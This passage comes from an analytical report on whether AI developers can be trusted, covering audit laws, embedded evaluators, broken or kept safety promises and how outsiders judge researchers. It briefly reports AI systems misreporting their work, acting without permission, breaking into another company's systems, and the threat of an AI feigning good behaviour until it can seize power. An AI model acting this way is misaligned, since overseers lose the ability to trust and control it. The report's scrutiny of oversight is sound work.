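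Moderate assurance takes months at least. The auditors get a partial view of the system's internals, can remove its safeguards, and see samples of its training and testing logs. They also read unredacted safety cases and interview staff from several departments. They must have access to records of how the company allocated its computing power, which could expose a training run nobody had mentioned. The highest level of assurance involves continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

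Without levels like these, "independently audited" could become another safety slogan. A company that gave auditors three weeks of API access and one that opened its records to them for a year could both truthfully use the phrase.

### Laws and promises at the end of 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it demand access to a model, including its source code, and either evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, so the company doesn't choose the inspector. Under Article 101 it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may evaluate a model only when the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a serious risk, so this is closer to a power to investigate than to a routine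 inspection of every builder.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each developer picks its own auditor. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, lets the developer pay the auditor but bans payments that depend on the audit's result. It also bars either party from having a financial interest in the other.

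The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The main weakness is that a company with a weak safety framework could follow it faithfully and pass. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following a framework that the developer wrote. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, a careless builder expected outside testers to cost it $150 million, so it would rather pay the fine if it could survive the publicity. The audits may also never begin. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the audit requirement makes the Illinois law more exposed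 to a federal challenge than similar laws in California and New York, which don't require audits.

California has decided to regulate the auditors first. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Builders don't have to use one, but they have some reason to, because a court may consider the audit if someone later sues over harm from the system. Those that do can pay for the work at market rates. A companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), will, starting in 2029, stop unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. Registered auditors won't be able to negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing.

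At the federal level, AI companies have only promised to be inspected. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all three. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The board committees are supposed to meet by 31 January 2027.

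### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord by letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, giving evaluators access like an employee's.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has begun giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. It announced this on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR team has six people, who use Anthropic's hardware and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two other tiers of evaluators with less access.

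OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors have also published accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
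| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without approval, apart from narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Narrow questions | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
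| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |

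METR's work at Anthropic is the closest of these to a general inspection. It covers the company's conduct as well as its models, and METR can tell the public when it disagrees with a redaction. OpenAI's arrangements look more like separate research projects. Apollo's may resemble moderate assurance in length and depth, but it covers a much narrower subject. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's pledge. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile.

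The companies also control much of what evaluators can learn from staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is useful because readers can treat frequent refusals as a warning, even without knowing what the staff said.

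Publication was in dispute until shortly before the first team started. According to sources cited in Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, partly because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Some secrecy about training methods is reasonable, but an outsider may need those details to judge the risk.

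Payment arrangements also vary. METR's *Featured Research* page says it takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to be another embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a harsh report than its fee, and a rule against paying for good results wouldn't remove that conflict of interest. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they evaluate.

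### Inspectors who need the company's help

A company that grants access voluntarily can offer less next time to an inspector who embarrasses it. Inspectors also depend on the company for practical support. When METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its team had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack.

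Inspectors who depend on a company sometimes criticize it anyway. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said publicly that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But this is evidence about only one company, and people who want uniform inspection don't want it to depend on each company's tolerance. They would rather have a law that gives inspectors a right of access and a public body that assigns inspectors, perhaps paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to.

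Legal powers wouldn't completely solve the problem. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. By then, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Even an experienced regulator with strong powers may rely on a company to explain its own system. Character therefore still matters somewhat under uniform rules, because an honest builder will volunteer a problem that the inspector didn't know to ask about.

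### Dangers that tests miss

AI inspectors don't yet have tests that reliably predict how a system will behave in use, whereas aircraft inspectors know a lot about how aircraft fail. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which researchers ran it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

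A pass is weak evidence that a system is safe if the inspectors catch only two in ten dangerous systems, as the weaker tests in the previous section do. The public might still trust it as much as a pass from inspectors who catch nine in ten, and a builder with doubts about its system might stop looking for faults once the system had passed.

Giving every builder the same test also lets them all train their systems to do well on it, so one blind spot could let the same fault through at every company. Using several inspectors with different methods would help, and California's law allows this by asking applicants to propose their own methods.

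Supporters of inspection can fairly reply that if the tests are bad, inspectors should look at other evidence too. Records of what an agent did in ordinary use avoid some of the difficulty, since the agent was doing real work at the time. Interviews might reveal that staff had doubts about a result. Without inspection, the public would rely on the same weak tests, run by a company that wants to release the product.

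None of this answers MIRI's worry about an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. If no available evidence could rule that out, an honest inspector would have to reject every sufficiently powerful system, however careful its builder. A regulator would then have to choose between banning such systems and accepting a risk that it couldn't measure.

### Builders below the thresholds

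The Illinois audits apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need over nine months to do 10^26 operations. Goertzel's Novamente would have been far below both thresholds.

The $500 million revenue threshold can also exempt a very capable project. Safe Superintelligence, for example, promised to avoid short-term commercial pressure. A well-funded company that did so by not selling products could train the most powerful model in the world without being audited under Illinois law. It would still have to publish a basic report when it deployed the model and tell the state about serious incidents. Someone who downloaded a large open model and retrained it to remove its safeguards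 would also escape the audit if their revenue was below the threshold.

In the United States, a one-seat ultralight aircraft that weighs less than 254 pounds needs no airworthiness certificate, which is reasonable because it mainly endangers its pilot. Small AI projects might be exempted from inspection because they are unlikely to build anything powerful, but if one did, its system could harm as many people as a large company's.

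In this report's first table, a careless amateur had a 0.5% chance of causing harm and a careless leading lab had a 15% chance. Inspectors with limited time should start with the lab. But if there were 100 such amateurs and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would cause harm would be 39%. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the danger comes from the field more than from any individual. The 39% figure is probably too high, since amateurs tend to fail for the same reasons. Still, a threshold that exempts each amateur because their individual risk is low could leave much of the total risk uninspected.

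Lowering the computing thresholds would bring in more of these projects, along with thousands of harmless ones, and a given ability tends to require less computing as methods improve. A regulator could instead base the threshold on what a system can do, but somebody would have to test the system, and a lone researcher may not tell anyone that it exists.

Donors and universities can make outside review a condition of their support. A researcher who pays for their own computers doesn't have to agree to that. Anyone worried about such a researcher has to judge them by what they have written and built and how they have behaved.

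## Have builders done what they said they would do?

An old promise is good evidence about a builder if it was specific and later became inconvenient to keep. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each withdrawn or fallen short of well-known promises. All three have also given something up to act on what they said.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, mostly specialised chips.) The announcement also advertised jobs, so the promise could help OpenAI recruit researchers long before it had to hand over most of the chips.

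The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to their claims. Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team received about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

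In a July 2024 letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI replied that it would, over multiple years. It also said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a social media post that NDTV reproduced.

The original announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. Research on stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice could count towards the 2024 version of the promise but not the 2023 version.

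The amount was vague too. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI can't break its promise until July 2027. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and that the company went on to use 1,500 units over the four years. It could then keep its promise with 20 units, or just over 1% of the total. (These numbers are invented.)

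OpenAI clearly didn't do what it had led people to expect, since it turned down the team's requests for chips and then disbanded the team. A defender could still argue that it hasn't yet broken the exact terms of its promise.

### Google's ban on weapons

In April 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Castelino reports a dozen resignations, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens. Google decided not to renew the contract.

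On 7 June, Google published its AI principles. It said it would not build weapons, or anything else with the "principal purpose" of injuring people or directly helping someone to injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

Google removed these bans on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the new version promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing for leadership in it. It added that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

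In 2018, Google's staff pressed it to do less military work. By 2025, the pressure had changed direction. Google was citing international competition, and Fortune (2025) notes that American AI companies had fewer obligations to the government. For example, they no longer had to share test results that revealed serious risks.

One of Google's reasons, the number of people using AI, has little to do with whether the company should build weapons. Its argument about democracies is relevant, and Google's leaders could sincerely have come to believe it between 2018 and 2025. They had also reserved the right to adapt, although they had called the principles "concrete standards" in the same document.

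The ban lasted six years and eight months, and Google gave up a contract when it left Maven. This is better evidence than words alone. But Google announced the ban to end a staff revolt, so it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believed and better evidence of what its employees would tolerate.

In the post that announced the change to its weapons ban, Google also published a stronger version of its Frontier Safety Framework, with a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. The framework is some evidence against the conclusion an outsider would have drawn from the weapons ban alone, that Google was becoming less careful in general.

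### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, setting out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

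Anthropic acted on part of the policy. In May 2025 it switched on its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical or biological weapons. It says it has introduced safeguards as a precaution when it wasn't sure that a model had crossed a threshold. A careful company would do that, though Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate was against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable states, which a RAND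 report had called "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

These are serious reasons to think that a pause would be expensive and might achieve little. But a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready only matters when they aren't. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time they were needed. In 2026, it cited that difficulty as a reason to drop the promise.

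Anthropic could fairly reply that if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, everyone might end up less safe. A company that comes to believe this should say so, and Anthropic did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was turning to arguments it found reasonable and giving up on hard commitments, but he still considered this "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". He's right that the announcement is evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model.

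Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced safety goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic promised to grade its own progress on them and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders will be able to check whether these reports appear on time, whereas they couldn't check a promise about a future emergency unless the emergency happened.

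The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between 2 April and 8 July. A company may have good reason to revise its policy often, such as correcting mistakes, but a policy it can rewrite every few weeks can't bind it very tightly.

Three days after version 3.0 came out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a single week, Anthropic withdrew one of its best-known promises and risked large losses to keep others. Anyone predicting its behaviour from a general opinion of whether it keeps its word would have got one of these wrong.

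### Weaker promises at other companies

OpenAI had already made its own rules more conditional in April 2025. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, later asked seven outside reviewers to assess nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

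Several of the reviewers are well known for worrying about advanced AI, so they may have been inclined to judge the companies harshly. Any such bias matters less here than it would for an overall grade, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy and see whether a company has removed a commitment. The seriousness of the removal is more a matter of opinion. A company that had only promised to "consider" pausing gave up less than one that had promised to pause.

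### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

When Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and Brockman responded that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They said it would rely heavily on testing models during development. The promise was fairly general, but in 2026 OpenAI took some expensive steps consistent with it.

That August, OpenAI said it had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after detecting safety risks in Astra, its next model (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). It paused training of its most promising models again in September. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

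InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't fully meet the company's standards. It was better than its predecessor at writing and long tasks, but in tests it more often gave users false accounts of what it had done. It also started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that might not have been safe.

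OpenAI's August pause is only moderate evidence of care, because a careless company might also have paused after so much bad publicity. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) mentions a similar incident at an Australian government agency. Altman had added to the pressure by calling for the industry to slow down.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the company found the faults in its own tests and gave up a product it could have sold. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further and use it for new models in the GPT-6 series. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

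These pauses were too short to show that OpenAI would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it. But they are evidence that companies sometimes accept delays for safety, and a company that has paused once knows more about how to do it again.

### The White House commitments

Individual cases can't show how often companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Fifteen companies had agreed in 2023 to eight voluntary commitments, which covered areas such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024.

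The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363. The whole team then settled the others.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

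The table gives the results for some of the indicators.

| What the companies committed to do | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
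| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell something. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but some companies got full marks because they didn't make models that generate them.

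The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the average can't have been higher than about 21%, and the lower figure must be the right one.

A zero in this study means the company hadn't published enough evidence, which is different from breaking a promise. A company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it. A high score can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for good steps even when the company also did something contradictory. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

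The study also can't show what the commitments achieved. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their existing practices fitted the commitments better. An outsider would need to know what a company was doing before it signed to tell whether the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for instance after six months, on what they have done about each commitment.

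The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more recent, but it grades safety practices in general and doesn't count kept promises. Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and wrote that practices still fell far short of emerging global standards.

### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have compared what people say with what they do far more often than anyone has for AI companies. Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) combined 88 studies that measured people's attitudes and their later behaviour. The average correlation was 0.38, so attitudes accounted for about 14% of the variation in behaviour.

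Suppose half the people in a study express a favourable attitude to something, such as giving blood, and half of everyone in the study later does it. With a correlation of 0.38, 69% of those who gave blood would have expressed the attitude, compared with 31% of those who didn't. The likelihood ratio is 69/31, or about 2.2.

Kraus also found that how well attitudes predict behavior depends heavily on what people are asked. Eight of the studies compared general attitudes with attitudes to the particular act the researchers were trying to predict. The last column below shows how an outsider's estimate of the chance that someone will act would change if it started at 30%.

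| Attitude | Correlation with behaviour | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General attitude, in the eight studies | 0.13 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Average over all 88 studies | 0.38 | 2.2 | 49% |
| Attitude to the particular act, in the eight studies | 0.54 | 3.3 | 59% |

If builders are anything like this, an outsider would do better to ask "Would you delay this model by three months if it failed this test?" than "Do you care about safety?"

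In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers had strengthened some people's intentions and compared them with a control group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The average person in the treated group had stronger intentions than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64% of it.

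Changing what people intend to do does change what they do, though a large change in intention produces a smaller change in behaviour. This is mildly encouraging for people who try to persuade builders to take risks seriously.

The figures apply only loosely to companies because the studies were about individuals, most of whom had little to gain by misleading the researchers. An AI company can gain staff and customers by sounding careful. Individuals also have to carry out their own intentions, while at a company one executive may make a promise that another has to fund, and either may leave before it is kept.

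Some differences between companies and individuals could make companies more reliable. A company can write a promise into a contract, give someone the job of keeping it, and set aside money for it. People who intend to exercise more usually can't do much of this. So the psychological research is a reason to expect a gap between what builders say and what they do, but not a good guide to its size.

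### Why builders fell short

The simplest explanation is insincerity, which fits OpenAI's promise of compute better than it fits the other cases. One of Kahn's sources said the team had trouble getting chips from the start, as one would expect if the leaders had never planned to provide them. But five others said that things got worse after the attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments about chips. The leaders may have meant the promise when they made it, and the people who still cared about it may then have lost power.

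Google and Anthropic look less insincere, because Google left Project Maven and kept its ban in place for years, and Anthropic built safeguards that its policy called for. A company that never meant any of what it said would probably have done less.

Both companies said that circumstances had changed. This is true, but it only partly excuses them, because a promise is useful for limiting what someone does when circumstances change. The excuse is stronger if nobody could have foreseen the change, but Anthropic had foreseen that it might be unable to meet its later safety standards alone. In 2023 it could have written down what it would do if governments didn't help.

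Competition best explains the pattern across companies. Four large builders weakened similar promises, more likely because they faced a common pressure than because their leaders all happened to become less careful. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts such weakening by teams whose lead is shrinking.

Broken promises are in some ways more worrying for an outsider when the cause is competition rather than insincerity. Customers and regulators can turn from an insincere company to another, but that doesn't help if competition makes every company abandon the same promise. In that case, replacing the people in charge won't help much either, and the promises will be weakest when several companies are close to building something dangerous.

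Vague wording made all of this easier. Nobody could calculate OpenAI's 20%, and Google's ban depended on a technology's "principal purpose", which a general-purpose model hardly has. An army could have used such a model to choose targets while Google maintained that the model's main purpose was something else. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a core reason their scorers disagreed about nearly a quarter of the pairs.

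A promise too vague to break doesn't distinguish careful builders from careless ones. A company may write vaguely because it wants a way out later, or because it doesn't yet know what it will need to do. An outsider can test which is true by asking the company to clarify. A company that was uncertain should be willing to add detail as it learns more, but when senators asked OpenAI about its 20% computing pledge a year later, it was still describing the pledge in broad terms.

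### Which promises held up

Anthropic's policy defined the ASL-3 safeguards in detail, and the company later put them in place. The policy left the higher levels largely undefined, and before reaching them Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The detailed part was also less demanding and came due sooner, so the detail may not be why Anthropic followed through. But a company that has worked out exactly what it must do is more likely to know whether it can do it.

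Builders also seem more likely to keep promises when the people affected can check them. In May 2024, after the news site Vox reported on exit agreements that restricted criticism of OpenAI, Altman promised to change them. By the end of July, OpenAI had told senators that it wouldn't enforce its ban on criticism unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Most of the evidence that it kept its word comes from OpenAI, but former employees could read their own contracts and would have had good reason to complain if it hadn't.

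The further away a promise is due, the more time a company has to withdraw it. If the chance of withdrawal is 20% each year, the promise has only a 41% chance of lasting four years. The yearly chance probably varies, and it may rise as keeping the promise becomes more expensive. An outsider should therefore give little weight to what a builder says it will do once it has built AGI, unless it has already started to act on the promise.

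These lessons come from a few famous cases, which aren't a random sample. Suppose companies make 100 promises and keep 80. If reporters write about half of the broken promises and 5% of the kept ones, they will cover ten broken promises and four kept ones. Someone who relied on the news would think that companies break about 71% of their promises, when they really break 20%. (These numbers are invented too.)

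The record can also be biased in builders' favor, because outsiders never find out about some broken promises. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their equity for talking, and if they had kept quiet, OpenAI might still appear to have kept its promise. Companies can also raise the share of promises they keep by promising things they already do.

The three companies with the best-known reversals also scored highest in the White House study. They may have promised more than the others, or had more people watching them. A builder that never promises to pause can't break that promise, so a ranking based only on broken promises would put it above Anthropic. For a fairer record, outsiders would have to write down every builder's promises when it makes them, before anyone knows which ones will become inconvenient.

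## Can outsiders tell which researchers are dangerous?

Outsiders can check a builder's record of promises only once the builder is prominent enough to have one. To identify dangerous builders earlier, they have to predict who will build something powerful and how that person will behave. There is some evidence on how well people make these predictions.

### Yudkowsky's lunch with a creationist

At an early AGI conference, Yudkowsky had lunch with a man who led a funded AGI project at a large corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power, and he was already rushing to write code. A remark about evolutionary psychology revealed that he was a creationist. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky says this was when he really grasped that nobody had to pass a test to start an AGI project.

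He thought most people at these conferences were about as capable as above-average scientists, which put them ahead of the typical attendee at an ordinary AI conference but behind leading figures such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and Peter Norvig, Google's research director. He attributed this to selection. In the early days nobody knew how hard AGI was, so people like McCarthy tried to build it. By 2008 the most capable researchers knew what they couldn't do and worked on other things, which left AGI mostly to people who didn't understand the difficulty.

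This was why he didn't panic when yet another project promised general intelligence in five years. He wrote that AGI researchers were "not even dangerous, as individuals", and that only "the mob of them" was. He compared the mob to natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping lucky successes and building on them. Ordinary researchers who shared their partial successes might produce an AI the same way, with about as little control over the result.

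Like Yudkowsky's later remark that Goertzel was harmless, this was a judgement of ability, and he based it largely on how people talked. Goertzel replied in the comments that he didn't trust Yudkowsky to assess people who thought very differently from himself. Nobody knew which kind of intelligence AGI would require, so a researcher who seemed mediocre to Yudkowsky might be excellent in a way he couldn't recognise. Yudkowsky also partly accepted an objection from the economist Robin Hanson that famous researchers might seem clever to him only because he used the same cues as the people who had made them famous. He answered that nobody could fake the mathematics in a conversation about mathematics, and that he had no better standard.

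### Shane Legg

Legg belonged to the world Yudkowsky was describing. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says Legg had once worked for him and suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" when Goertzel needed a book title around 2002. Legg co-founded DeepMind two years after telling Yudkowsky that somebody else would probably build AGI first. Google bought the company in 2014.

Yudkowsky hadn't named Legg, and he had allowed for exceptions, including anyone who spoke "fluent Bayesian" (reasoned easily in terms of probability). He may have considered Legg one of them. But a judgement with such a flexible exception is hard to test, and it wouldn't have helped an outsider who didn't speak fluent Bayesian.

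The claim about the mob has proved more accurate. No individual designed today's models. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Yudkowsky had also warned that a breakthrough could bring much more capable people into the field, as the success of deep learning did in the 2010s. One commenter came closer to predicting where this would happen, suspecting that AGI would come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search. Another replied that Google seemed to be making a show of not trying to build it.

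Yudkowsky's judgement missed that one person can have a large effect on what the mob does. Legg and his co-founders raised money, hired researchers and convinced Google that AGI was worth buying. Altman, Musk and others then started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Someone can start this without being able to design a mind alone, the ability Yudkowsky was looking for over lunch. When a commenter challenged him, he said he had never claimed that these people couldn't contribute, only that they couldn't have "cracked it".

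He could also have been right about nearly everyone he met. Suppose 200 people attended a conference and one of them later co-founded a leading lab. Someone who called all 200 harmless would be right about 99.5% of them but wrong about the future co-founder, the only one who mattered.

An outsider who preferred to judge Legg by his words would have found plenty of them. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg ended a talk in October 2009 with a slide about a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* mentions a candid interview he gave LessWrong in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded. In it, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked about human extinction, he put the chance of it happening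 within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

People who treat stated beliefs as evidence would consider these good answers. Legg saw the danger, gave figures and admitted how little he knew. He also explained why he wouldn't wait for a theory of safety. Researchers didn't yet agree on what intelligence was or how an AGI would work, so he thought abstract analysis of how to make one safe would be "very shaky". He worried that companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. If OpenAI's founders were telling the truth about their motives, his own company then helped start one.

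The interview was much less useful for predicting whether Legg would build anything. Its introduction described him as a computer scientist who had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, but it didn't mention DeepMind. The one clue came when he was asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding between them. In 2013 DeepMind published a system that learned to play seven Atari games from screen images. It didn't transfer much between games, but a reader of the interview could have recognised the plan.

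### Dario Amodei in 2011

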